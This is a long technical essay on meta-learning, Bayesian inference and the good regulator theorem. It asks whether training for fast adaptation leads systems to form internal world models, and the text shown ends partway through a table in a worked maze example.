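# Meta-learning and internal world models: does selection for fast learning make systems model their environment?

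## Learning to learn, and what counts as an internal world model

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. An ordinary learning program starts each problem nearly from scratch and may need hundreds of thousands of practice steps. A meta-trained program uses what its earlier tasks had in common and may need only a few attempts. A world model is an internal representation that can be used to predict how an environment behaves, including how it responds to actions. Forming such a model could help a system learn quickly, just as forming a map would help someone who had to find their way around a new building every morning. Whether training for fast learning produces a world model depends on the training and on what counts as a model.

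### One maze or many

An agent, meaning a program that observes, acts and receives rewards, can be trained by reinforcement learning to find a target in a maze. After each run, an algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. If the maze never changes, the weights can simply encode the way to the target. According to *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), training on one maze produces the solution to that maze, while training on mazes from a broad class produces a general strategy for exploring new ones. An agent trained on one maze hardly needs a memory. In the experiments of *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), a network that reacted only to its current view was competitive with a network with memory on unchanging mazes, even though a single view could be ambiguous.

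Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, built the many-maze version. Their agent saw small images of corridors. It earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every time step and a small amount for hitting a wall. It had two attempts, or episodes, of up to 250 steps at each maze, with the walls and target unchanged between them. It trained on 1,000 random 5×5 layouts and was tested on 1,000 others. On the new mazes, the average successful path shortened from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, so the agent was carrying something over from one episode to the next. The benefit shrank on 9×9 mazes, a size not used in training. The second path was no longer than the first in 71.4% of these mazes, compared with 91.7% of the small ones.

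Learning happens here at two very different speeds. The outer loop is the slow training across mazes, which changes the weights and produces the inner loop, the fast learning within one maze. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes this as optimisation on two levels, in which one algorithm learns another algorithm, which in turn learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions). What the outer loop can teach depends on the task distribution, the collection of tasks, with their probabilities, from which training draws. For Duan's agent, these tasks are small random mazes with the target in a random place. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that meta-training needs much more data than ordinary training, and that it fits the learning procedure to the training tasks, which can make the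 procedure worse on others.

Duan's agent is a case of memory-based meta-learning. Its network is recurrent, which means that part of its activity, the hidden state $h$, passes from each time step to the next:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's current observation, and $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are its last action and reward. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed while the agent is in a given maze, so everything it learns there has to be stored in $h$, which carries over between episodes and resets when a new maze begins. The agent explores without being programmed to. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the incentive comes from adding up reward over several episodes, since what the agent finds out early helps it earn more reward later. In-context learning in language models has the same structure, because the models pick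 up a task from examples in their input with no change of weights.

Gradient-based meta-learning lets the inner loop change the weights as well, but only by a few small steps. The best-known method is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. It looks for initial weights $\theta$ from which a little ordinary training goes a long way. For each sampled task $i$, the algorithm collects some data, computes the loss $L_i$ (the error, or the reward with its sign reversed), and takes a step downhill:

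$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

It then tries out the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ on fresh data from the same task, and uses the result to correct the starting point:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the step sizes. The outer update changes $\theta$ to improve the network's performance after adaptation, which requires differentiating through the inner gradient step. A maze agent of this kind would run some episodes with its initial weights, adjust them, and then run more episodes.

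Beck and colleagues note that a MAML agent has to wait for complete episodes before it can update, whereas a recurrent agent can change its behaviour after a single step. But MAML's inner loop is a general-purpose learning rule, so under the right conditions it can still make progress on an unfamiliar task, while recurrent agents often generalise poorly beyond their training distribution. Memory-based learners, such as recurrent agents, are easier to examine for a world model because they store what they have learned about the present task separately from what they learned in training.

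### The unknown task as a hidden state

The standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In a maze, the transition function amounts to the map, because it determines which cell each move leads to. An agent that knows the map and sees its current position does not need to remember the past, but a meta-learner lacks the map. Beck and colleagues handle this by including the task in the state. The full state is then the pair $(M, s_t)$, where $M$ is the maze and $s_t$ is the agent's position in it, and the agent observes only $s_t$ and its rewards. Not knowing the task is therefore a special case of not seeing the whole state, so the theory of partially observable decision problems applies. The case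 is special because the hidden part $M$ stays constant for the whole trial, which is the series of episodes in one maze.

The best such an agent can do is act on its belief state, meaning the probabilities of the hidden facts given everything it has observed so far. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) use the example of a grid with a goal in one of several cells. At first, every candidate cell is equally likely. When the agent enters a cell and finds nothing, that cell's probability drops to zero and the probability it had is divided among the remaining candidates.

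A belief state is one example of a sufficient statistic, a summary of past data that loses nothing relevant to the task. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, then after $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails the probability that the next toss gives heads is

$$\frac{n_H + 1}{n_H + n_T + 2}$$

The counts of heads and tails are sufficient for prediction, since heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same prediction. A complete record of the tosses would also be sufficient, but it would store their order unnecessarily. The pair of counts is minimal because it keeps only what the task requires. Ortega and colleagues stress that training on prediction error does not force a network's memory to be minimal. Two training runs from different random starting points can also produce differently organised memories.

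A Bayes-optimal agent achieves the best average score possible, given the task distribution and the data seen so far. On Zintgraf's grid, it searches the candidate cells in a sensible order. Posterior sampling, a common shortcut, picks one candidate at random, walks straight to it, and then picks again, so it crosses the same cells several times. From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent performed as well as an agent that knew the goal, while posterior sampling needed six episodes to reach that level. In some mazes, a lucky guess can still beat the Bayes-optimal agent's careful search. The agent explores only as far as doing so raises its expected total score over the time left. Memory-based training is meant to produce this policy directly, though the result may fall short of it.

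Regret measures how far a result falls short of the best achievable one. In the maze, it can be measured as the reward a walker who already has the map would earn over the whole trial, minus the reward the agent earns. Even a Bayes-optimal agent has some regret by that standard, because it has to use some of its steps to explore. Duan and colleagues observe that training an agent to maximize total reward over a trial is equivalent to training it to minimize cumulative regret.

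### Scoring the learning or the result

Selection for learning efficiency is any process, whether training, evolution or design, that keeps the systems with the least total loss over the whole course of learning. Suppose two maze agents both reach the target in 20 steps by their tenth episode, but one has done so since the second episode and the other only since the ninth. They get the same score for final skill, but the first agent scores much better over the whole course of learning.

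In the survey by Beck and colleagues the difference comes down to a single number $K$ in the training objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G_k\right]$$

The trial has $H$ episodes, numbered from 0, and $G_k$ is the reward from episode $k$, averaged over the agent's runs in task $M$. With $K=0$ every episode counts, as it does for Duan's agent, apart from a discount on later rewards. A larger $K$ lets the agent explore for some episodes without mistakes lowering its score. MAML typically counts only the returns of the policy produced by the last update, so it rewards skill after a short period of learning, regardless of how much reward the agent lost during that period.

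An experiment by Duan and colleagues suggests that scoring every step does not always favour a fuller model of the environment. They tested their method against human-designed algorithms on random environments with ten states and five actions, in episodes of ten steps. Over ten episodes, the meta-trained agent collected 156.2 points on average and the best of its rivals 150.2. Over a hundred episodes it fell behind, with 1,913.7 points against 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think the agent did better early on because it exploited sooner. A hundred steps are too few to estimate how the whole environment behaves, they argue, so an agent does better to settle for what already works. If they are right, pressure to learn fast can favour a partial model over a complete one.

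### Five senses of having a world model

When Ortega and colleagues write that meta-trained systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model, they choose a cautious phrase. Other researchers mean a good deal more by having a model. At least five claims are in circulation, here in order of how much they assert about the system:

1. As-if model: the system behaves as it would if it had a world model.
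2. Recoverable model: an observer can compute a world model from the system's choices.
3. Stored information: the system's memory carries the information that a world model would contain.
4. Matching updates: each new observation changes the memory in the way it would change the state of the model.
5. Planning: the system predicts what would follow from different actions, and uses the predictions to choose.

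An agent can behave as if it had a map without giving an observer enough information to draw one. Suppose it finds the target in a maze in the first episode and walks straight back to it in the second, as a person with a map would. It would take the same walks in another maze that differed only in some corridor off the route, so an observer couldn't tell from those walks which maze the agent was in. To recover the whole map, the observer would have to send the agent to many different targets and watch which way it turned.

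An observer can sometimes recover a model of a maze from an agent's behavior even though the agent's memory stores none. Suppose the maze has a signpost at every junction and the agent can read them. An observer could send the agent anywhere and work out the entire layout from its turns, yet the agent's memory may be empty, because the information is on the signposts. Much the same is true of an agent that has trained for years in a single maze and knows the way to every corner, except that its map is in the weights.

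A memory can contain information about the target's location without updating it correctly on new evidence. Suppose an agent's memory records the colour of the walls it has passed, and targets are usually near red walls. Someone who could read the memory could then guess the target's location better than chance. When the agent looks into a red dead end and finds it empty, a proper belief state would rule out that cell and raise the odds of the others, but this agent's memory does neither. Duan's agent may have had a fault of this sort, since it occasionally found the target in the first episode and went on searching in the second. We can't tell from the path lengths whether the location had dropped out of its memory or was still there but didn't influence the choice of action.

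VariBAD, built by Zintgraf and colleagues, is an example of matching updates without planning. Its encoder turns the agent's experience into an approximate belief about the current task. During training, a decoder has to predict states and rewards from that belief, including future ones, which trains the encoder to keep the belief accurate. After training, the decoder is not used, and the policy responds directly to the belief. In the maze, such an agent would keep an up-to-date list of the cells where the target could still be and have a trained reaction to every such list. It would never work out in advance where a corridor leads, as a planning agent would before moving.

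The order is not strict. An agent's memory can contain a full map that the agent never acts on, and an agent that plans with a wrong map can behave like one that has no map.

### General knowledge and the map of the present maze

The phrase "world model" also runs together two things that a meta-trained system might know. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, separate them as part of a proposal for testing AI systems on unfamiliar games. An instance world model describes one particular environment, and their example is a person's mental map of New York City. An abstract world model consists of principles that hold across environments, such as the understanding of physics that the same person takes along when moving to another city. They arrange the two in a hierarchy, in which the abstract model $\Omega_2$ says which instance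 models $\Omega_1$ are plausible before any data $e$ come in. With just these two levels, and the abstract one taken as given, their rule for learning reduces to

$$P(\Omega_1 \mid e, \Omega_2) \propto P(e \mid \Omega_1)\, P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2)$$

A good abstract model makes learning fast because it rules out most candidates from the start.

Roughly speaking, a memory-based maze agent keeps its general knowledge of mazes in its weights and its knowledge of the current maze in its activity. Every training maze has solid walls and a target that stays in place between episodes, so the outer loop can build these facts into the weights. Only the hidden state can hold the target's location in the current maze, and the agent loses it when the trial ends. A MAML agent keeps both kinds of knowledge in its weights, the general part in the starting point and the particular part in the adjustment.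 The distinction blurs altogether in the one-maze agent, because nothing in its training separates what is true of mazes in general from what is true of that one. The five senses apply at both levels, and evidence for a model at one level is not evidence for a model at the other. A network may have learned the regularities of a thousand mazes and still keep only a sketchy record of the maze it is in.

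### Brooks and Kirsh on doing without a model

Competent behaviour may not need an internal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, rejected the usual design in which the parts of a robot pass descriptions of the world to one another. He built robots out of parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the world through perception and action, and reported that they ran without supervision in ordinary offices. On this view, a creature that knows where and when to look can use the world as its memory instead of storing a copy. Brooks objected to elaborate symbolic models and to planning with them. His robots did contain signals that varied with edges and other features of their surroundings, so they represented something in the weak sense of storing information. Critics have often taken him to advocate no representation, as he remarked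 in a later passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, replied that acting on present cues works only where those cues are enough. They are enough in a jigsaw puzzle, because a piece that fits now will not cause trouble later. A creature has to remember and look ahead where there are dead ends, traps or loops, or where something it cannot sense matters. Kirsh grants that a simple mechanism with a few internal states can cope as long as the future follows simply from what the creature now perceives, but he thinks it becomes unreliable once the future branches. Brooks's robots are well suited to a maze with signposts. Without signposts, an agent that has two episodes to learn the maze must at least remember in the second episode where the target was in the first.

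## Why training for fast adaptation rewards Bayesian inference

An agent in a maze without signposts has to remember what it finds and weigh that evidence. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. Ortega and colleagues argue that a memory-based learner with the best possible average score over a task distribution will behave as if it followed this rule, even though nobody programs the rule into it. The argument is simplest for a system that predicts but does not act.

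### Scoring predictions across tasks

In each round of training, the trainer picks a task $M$ with probability $P(M)$, and the task generates a sequence of observations. Before each observation, the network assigns a probability to every possible outcome, using only the observations so far. The network starts each task with its memory in the same state and receives no label for the task.

Each prediction costs the network its log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, and certainty in the right outcome costs nothing. Over a whole sequence $x$ the losses add up to $-\log \pi(x)$, where $\pi(x)$ is the product of the network's step-by-step probabilities. The average over tasks and sequences is

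$$\sum_M P(M) \sum_x P(x \mid M)\,[-\log \pi(x)] = -\sum_x P(x) \log \pi(x)$$

with

$$P(x) = \sum_M P(M)\, P(x \mid M)$$

The loss depends on the sequence and not on the task behind it, so the task drops out on the right-hand side. What remains is the mixture $P(x)$, the probability of the sequence for someone who knows the task distribution but not the task. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, give a short proof that no predictor does better on average than the mixture itself. The expected loss of any predictor $\pi$ exceeds that of the mixture by

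$$\sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $P$ assign the same probability to every sequence.

A mixture sounds like a fixed average, but it adapts as observations come in. Dividing its probability for the sequence up to step $t$ by its probability for the sequence up to the step before gives the next prediction:

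$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t})$$

Each possible task contributes a prediction, weighted by the task's posterior probability, which is its probability given the observations so far. By Bayes' rule, that posterior is proportional to the task's prior $P(M)$ times the probability of those observations under that task.

### Two coins

Suppose a trainer picks one of two coins with equal probability. One lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The trainer tosses the chosen coin repeatedly and asks for a prediction before each toss. If the first tosses all come up heads, the best predictor behaves as follows.

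| Heads so far | Probability of the 0.8 coin | Prediction of heads | Total excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.791 | 0.98 |

For example, the prediction after one head is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The last column compares the learner with a predictor that is given the coin's bias from the start.

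Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. A head and a tail therefore cancel, and the prediction depends only on the difference $d$ between the number of heads and the number of tails:

$$P(\text{heads}) = 0.2 + 0.6 \times \frac{4^d}{1 + 4^d}$$

The network can discard everything else about the past, including the number of tosses. In the earlier example, the coin could have any bias, so the predictor needed both counts. Here the task distribution is narrower, so less memory is enough.

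The best a network with no memory can do here is predict 0.5 every time, for a loss of 1 bit per toss. A predictor that knows the coin has an average loss of 0.72 bits per toss. Over a hundred tosses, the memoryless network loses about 28 bits more than the informed predictor, while the Bayesian learner loses at most 1 bit more. Genewein and colleagues prove more generally that if two tasks require predictions that remain different over time, no memoryless predictor can approach the Bayesian mixture on both, however large the network.

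### Where the prior and the update rule come from

The network can learn the right predictions even though nothing in the training procedure computes a posterior, because the frequencies in the training data already follow Bayes' rule. In 1,000 training sequences, 500 from each coin, about 400 of the sequences from the 0.8 coin begin with a head, as do about 100 of those from the 0.2 coin. Of these 500 sequences, about 320 from the first coin and 20 from the second continue with another head. The total is 340 out of 500, or 68%, which is the Bayesian prediction. A network can therefore make this prediction by matching how often heads follows heads in its training data, without separately calculating the probability of each coin.

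Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as filtered by Bayes' rule. To a system that has seen the past observations, the next one looks as if it came from a mixture of the tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The prior comes from how often each task appears in training, and the update rule comes from how the tasks' sequences continue. Training thus turns inference into curve fitting. Computer scientists call this amortisation, which means doing the heavy computation once, in advance, so that each later inference takes only a quick pass through the network.

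The loss function determines which part of the posterior the network should output. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, train networks on simulated datasets and score each output against the true answer. Under squared error, the ideal estimate of an unknown quantity is its posterior mean. Under log-loss, the ideal output for identifying which of several models produced the data is the posterior probability of each model. After one head, a network trained to estimate the coin's bias should therefore output 0.68, and one trained to identify the coin should assign the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.8.

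A designer may not need to divide the data into tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider a learner with a finite memory that reads one endless stream from a single source. Because the memory is finite, it must return to some state repeatedly, and each stretch of data between returns works like a fresh sample from a set of tasks. Learning from a long enough window of the stream then amounts to meta-learning. The drawback is that the designer hasn't chosen the tasks and so can't easily control what the system learns to learn.

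### What ignorance of the task costs

The limit of 1 bit in the coin example is a case of a general bound. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, so it is at least as large as the term for the true task $M^*$:

$$P(x_{1:t}) \geq P(M^*)\, P(x_{1:t} \mid M^*)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality, and rearranging gives

$$-\log P(x_{1:t}) + \log P(x_{1:t} \mid M^*) \leq -\log P(M^*)$$

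The left-hand side is the Bayesian predictor's total excess loss over a predictor that knew the task from the start. With two equally likely tasks it is at most 1 bit, and with 1,024 it is at most 10 bits. The bound holds for every sequence of every length, including misleading runs of tosses, so the average excess per observation falls towards zero at least as fast as $1/t$. The bound requires the true task to have a positive prior probability. It doesn't apply in this form if the prior spreads continuously over all coin biases between 0 and 1, because each individual bias then has probability zero.

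The prior can also cover a very wide range of tasks. Ortega and colleagues give the example of all programs for a universal computer, where a program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$. The excess loss is then at most the length of the program that generates the data. The resulting ideal predictor, known as Solomonoff induction, cannot be run on any real computer. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) reports an attempt to approximate it by training networks on the output of such programs, with the aim of teaching them strategies that work for almost any computable pattern.

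### From predicting to acting

An agent's actions affect what it finds out. Imagine a game that uses the same one of the two coins in all ten rounds. In each round, the player can either call heads or tails, which earns 1 point if the call is right, or inspect the coin, which earns nothing but shows which coin it is. The player doesn't see the results of the tosses until the end of the game.

One of the two training templates in Ortega and colleagues requires an expert policy for every training task, one that already knows the task. The network is trained to minimise its log-loss in predicting the expert's action at each step. As before, the best prediction averages the experts' choices, weighted by the posterior probability of each task. An agent that draws its actions from this prediction is doing Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, with a new task sampled at every step.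 This can make its behaviour erratic, so some versions of Thompson sampling keep the same sampled task for a whole episode.

During this training, the agent must choose the actions itself, and the experts supply only the correct answers. If the experts played, a call of heads would be good evidence of the 0.8 coin, since they know which coin it is. A network trained on records of their games could then treat its own first guess as evidence about the coin. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by treating actions as interventions, which leave the posterior unchanged, and updating only on what the agent observes afterwards.

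A Thompson-sampling agent never inspects the coin, because no expert needs to. It calls heads or tails at random and earns an average of 5 points over the ten rounds. Inspecting first would use up one round but earn an average of 0.8 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 7.2.

The other template does without experts and trains on reward. For every available action, the network estimates the total reward still to come, $q_t(a_t)$. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the reward that follows plus the next estimate:

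$$\left(r_t + q_{t+1}(a_{t+1}) - q_t(a_t)\right)^2$$

The agent starts by acting almost at random and gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. In the coin game, inspecting earns no reward itself, but after it the agent can expect 7.2 points from the later rounds, and training passes this value back to the decision to inspect. Calling in the first round and inspecting in the second is worth only 6.9 points. In a two-round game, inspecting first would be worth 0.8 points and calling twice 1 point, so a Bayes-optimal agent would not inspect.

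Training an agent this way is much harder than training a predictor, because the agent's policy determines which data it sees, and that policy keeps changing. An agent that settles too soon on calling may never learn how useful inspection is, so Ortega's template slowly reduces the randomness in the agent's choices.

### What the proof covers

The derivation describes an ideal learner. Genewein and colleagues name two conditions for a trained network to match it. Some setting of the weights must produce the Bayes-optimal predictions, and training must find that setting. If both hold, the network has an as-if model on the training distribution, which is the weakest of the five senses of "model".

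The proof also implies that a perfect predictor's memory must hold all the past information relevant to its later predictions, because it makes them using only its memory and new observations. In the coin game, an observer could work out $d$ from the predictions alone and would see it rise by one after each head. Perfect prediction therefore requires both the stored information and the matching updates, but only as far as they affect the predictions. It does not determine the format, since the memory may hold more than it needs, and the observer might need a very complicated translation to find $d$ in the network's activity.

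A system can predict perfectly without identifying the task. Ortega and colleagues note that the mixture's predictions converge to those of the true task, but the posterior probabilities may not converge, because tasks that imply the same future observations can't be told apart. An agent that acts needs to know even less. Once it has inspected the coin, it only has to remember which side to call, not that the probability is 0.8. It also doesn't have to plan, because it learned the value of each action during training.

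Networks can come close to the Bayesian ideal on problems where researchers can calculate it. Genewein and colleagues had networks predict tosses of a coin whose bias changed at unannounced moments, so the best predictor had to weigh many possible histories of changes. On sequences of 256 tosses, the best training runs of almost every type of network came close to the exact Bayesian algorithm, though simple recurrent networks did slightly worse on one kind of sequence. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) had found a similar match in simpler prediction tasks and two-armed bandits in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*.

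*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the squared error of an in-context learner into the gap between its predictions and the exact Bayesian ones, and the uncertainty that no learner can avoid. More training examples cannot remove this uncertainty, which only further observations of the new task can reduce. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a mixture of linear and nonlinear curve-fitting tasks for which they knew the exact Bayesian answer. The gap shrank as the number and length of training sequences grew. A formula that combined the two explained 91% of the gap's variation, while formulas with only one of them explained 3% or less. They proved an upper limit on the gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, but their experiments used a standard one.

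A system with a small average error can still have a large error on a rare task. If the average error is $\eta$, the error on a task with prior probability $P(M)$ can be as large as $\eta / P(M)$, so the error on a one-in-a-million task could be a million times the average. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that with the prior over programs, errors of this order do occur for infinitely many environments. It also describes extending the Bayesian account to imperfectly trained networks as an open problem.

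Even the ideal learner has no guarantee outside the task distribution. If the two-coin predictor is given a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the difference $d$ drifts upwards and the predictor becomes practically certain that it has the 0.8 coin. It then loses about 0.15 bits on every toss, and the limit of 1 bit no longer applies. The networks that Genewein and colleagues trained also applied patterns from training to new settings. In their main training streams, a change of bias was most likely halfway through, at step 128. When one network read a sequence of 512 tosses with no changes, its predictions were worst around step 128 and again around step 384. A real network may also fail in ways the ideal learner does not, for instance by memorising its training tasks when there are few of them.

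### Gradient-based meta-learning as hierarchical Bayes

MAML, which adapts a network's weights by a few gradient steps from a learned starting point, also has a Bayesian interpretation, but for a different reason. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, start from a statistical model with two levels. Shared parameters $\theta$ define a prior over the weights $\phi_i$ suited to each task $i$, and these weights determine the probability of the task's data $D_i$. The best $\theta$ makes the data from all the tasks as probable as possible:

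$$p(D \mid \theta) = \prod_i \int p(D_i \mid \phi_i)\, p(\phi_i \mid \theta)\, d\phi_i$$

Estimating a prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. The integral is usually too hard to compute for a neural network. MAML in effect replaces it with a single set of weights for each task, found by taking a few gradient steps from $\theta$.

Stopping gradient descent early has the same effect as a prior centred on the starting point. Suppose a learner has to estimate one number, starts with a guess of 10 and observes 14, with a noise variance of 1. If each gradient step covers half the remaining distance, the estimate is 12 after one step and 13 after two. Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior centred on 10 also gives 12 if the prior's variance is 1, and 13 if it is 3. Taking another step is therefore equivalent to widening the prior. Grant and colleagues show that this equivalence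 is exact for linear regression with squared error. The adapted weights are the most probable ones given the data and a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights, with a spread that depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs.

The claim is weaker for nonlinear networks. The adapted weights are the peak of an implicit posterior, but the loss, the starting point and early stopping together define its prior, so the Bayesian description makes fewer independent predictions about what the network will do.

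A single best estimate also leaves out uncertainty. After one head, a learner that commits to the more probable of the two coins predicts heads with probability 0.8, while the mixture predicts 0.68. The learner's expected loss on the next toss is about 0.06 bits higher. Grant and colleagues propose a correction based on how sharply the posterior peaks around the estimate. A later method, amortized Bayesian meta-learning, represents each task's weights by a Gaussian distribution. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) adapts that method to language models.

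According to *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025), all meta-learning methods do part of inference in advance, but they differ in which part. A memory-based learner acquires the whole update rule in training, whereas MAML has gradient descent built in. A built-in rule can help on an unfamiliar task, such as predicting the 60% coin. Given enough tosses and steps, a learner that adjusts its predicted probability of heads by gradient steps will approach 0.6, while the ideal memory-based learner for the two-coin game will keep predicting 0.8.

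## When a limited memory must store a model of the environment

A perfect predictor's memory can hold more than its predictions require. It could be a complete log of every observation, which few people would call a model. Several theorems are attempts to identify when a successful system must store its beliefs about the environment and nothing else. They go back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals.

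### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that a successful controller needs a model of what it controls. They concluded that a brain that efficiently keeps its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment.

In their setup, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator picks an action, and the state and the action together fix an outcome $Z$. Regulation succeeds when the outcome varies as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by entropy:

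$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z) \log P(z)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose hot, mild and cold days are equally common, and a greenhouse controller opens the vents on hot days, does nothing on mild days, and turns on the heating on half of the cold days. The greenhouse is at the right temperature on five days out of six and too cold on the other, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. Heating on every cold day would reduce the entropy to zero.

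The proof generalises this step. A regulator whose actions in one state lead to different outcomes can always lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. It could still choose at random between two heaters that work equally well, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator takes one action in each state, so its action is a function of the state.

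In the theorem, "model" means only that function. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator could copy the system's state to its output (an identity function) and still qualify, however complex the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator receives the exact state, so it never has to infer anything. The "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is too strong, since they allow that needlessly complex regulators can be optimal without being models.

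Wentworth first drops the assumption of perfect knowledge. His regulator sees only an observation $x$ and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If two observations lead to the same posterior $P(S \mid x)$, each action has the same expected payoff after both, so a regulator without unnecessary variation acts the same way.

In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Alfred Harwood (2025) proves the matching result for a regulator that minimises entropy, and also lets chance affect the outcome. Entropy is harder to handle because the regulator can't minimise it separately for each observation. If it makes the greenhouse reliably warm after one thermometer reading and reliably cold after another, the outcome has zero entropy in each case but can have up to 1 bit overall. Harwood therefore fixes the regulator's behaviour for all observations but one, and varies the probability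 $q$ that it takes the first of two actions there. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of two distributions, with weights $q$ and $1-q$. A mixture's entropy is never less than the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so the minimum lies at $q=0$ or $q=1$ unless both actions have the same effect.

Harwood points out that these results concern only how a regulator's actions depend on its inputs. They therefore show only that the regulator acts as if it had a model of its environment. A greenhouse controller, for example, could satisfy them with a printed table that lists an action for every thermometer reading.

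### A memory between two rounds of data

Wentworth's main theorem gives the regulator a memory. After the first observation $x$, the regulator stores $h(x)$ and loses access to $x$. A second input $y$ then determines which decision problem it faces, and it must choose an action $a$ using only $h(x)$ and $y$. The payoff $u(a, S, y)$ depends on the action, the hidden state $S$ and the problem. For simplicity, suppose $y$ gives no evidence about $S$.

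A player who still had $x$ would choose

$$a^*(x, y) = \arg\max_a \sum_S P(S \mid x)\, u(a, S, y)$$

Assume that there is always a single best action. For each $x$, the best actions for all possible values of $y$ make up a strategy. The proof compares two first observations, $x$ and $x'$:

1. If $x$ and $x'$ give the same posterior, they have the same strategy, because the formula contains $x$ only through $P(S \mid x)$.
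2. If they give different posteriors, they have different strategies. This step needs a sufficiently rich set of problems: for any two different posteriors, at least one possible $y$ must call for different actions.
3. If the strategies differ, the memories must differ. With the same memory, the regulator would act identically after $x$ and $x'$ in every problem, and at least one of those actions would be wrong.
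4. If the strategies are the same, the smallest adequate memory doesn't distinguish $x$ from $x'$, because storing the difference would take extra information without ever changing an action.

Together, these steps give

$$h(x) = h(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

The memory's states therefore correspond one-to-one to the possible posteriors. Wentworth assumes a unique best action for convenience and argues that the conclusion holds without this assumption, though he doesn't work out the details. If actions can tie for best, step 2 needs a problem in which the two posteriors share no best action.

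Wentworth lists four conditions under which a regulator must use a model internally:

1. It has to make optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in more than one round, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
3. Storing information is costly, so the memory holds as little as optimal play allows.
4. Later information can choose among many problems, enough to make any two different posteriors call for different actions in at least one of them.

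Unlike the earlier versions, this result constrains the regulator's internal state. The memory contains the information in the posterior and nothing more, so the regulator has a model in the sense of stored information. If the conditions hold after every observation in a long series, the memory must also change in step with the posterior, which gives matching updates. But the theorem does not specify how the memory encodes the posterior. The memory could label posteriors with arbitrary numbers, and similar beliefs need not have similar labels. The regulator also need not plan, since it could look up its action in a table with one entry for each pair of $h$ and $y$.

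### A guess and a bet

Suppose a maze has a target in either its east wing or its west wing. The agent first sees a wall that is red, blue or green. If the wall is red, there is a 60% chance that the target is in the east wing. If it is blue or green, the chance is 70%. Later the agent has to act without seeing the wall again.

If its only task is to guess the likelier wing, it should guess east every time, whatever the colour. The smallest adequate memory therefore has a single state and stores nothing.

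Now add a second possible task. The agent may accept or refuse a bet that wins 7 points if the target is in the east wing and loses 13 if it is in the west wing. With probability $p$ for the east wing, the expected gain is

$$7p - 13(1 - p) = 20p - 13$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.65, so the agent should refuse after a red wall and accept after the other two.

| Wall | Probability of east | Expected gain from the bet | Memory for the guess alone | Memory for guess and bet |
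|---|---|---|---|---|
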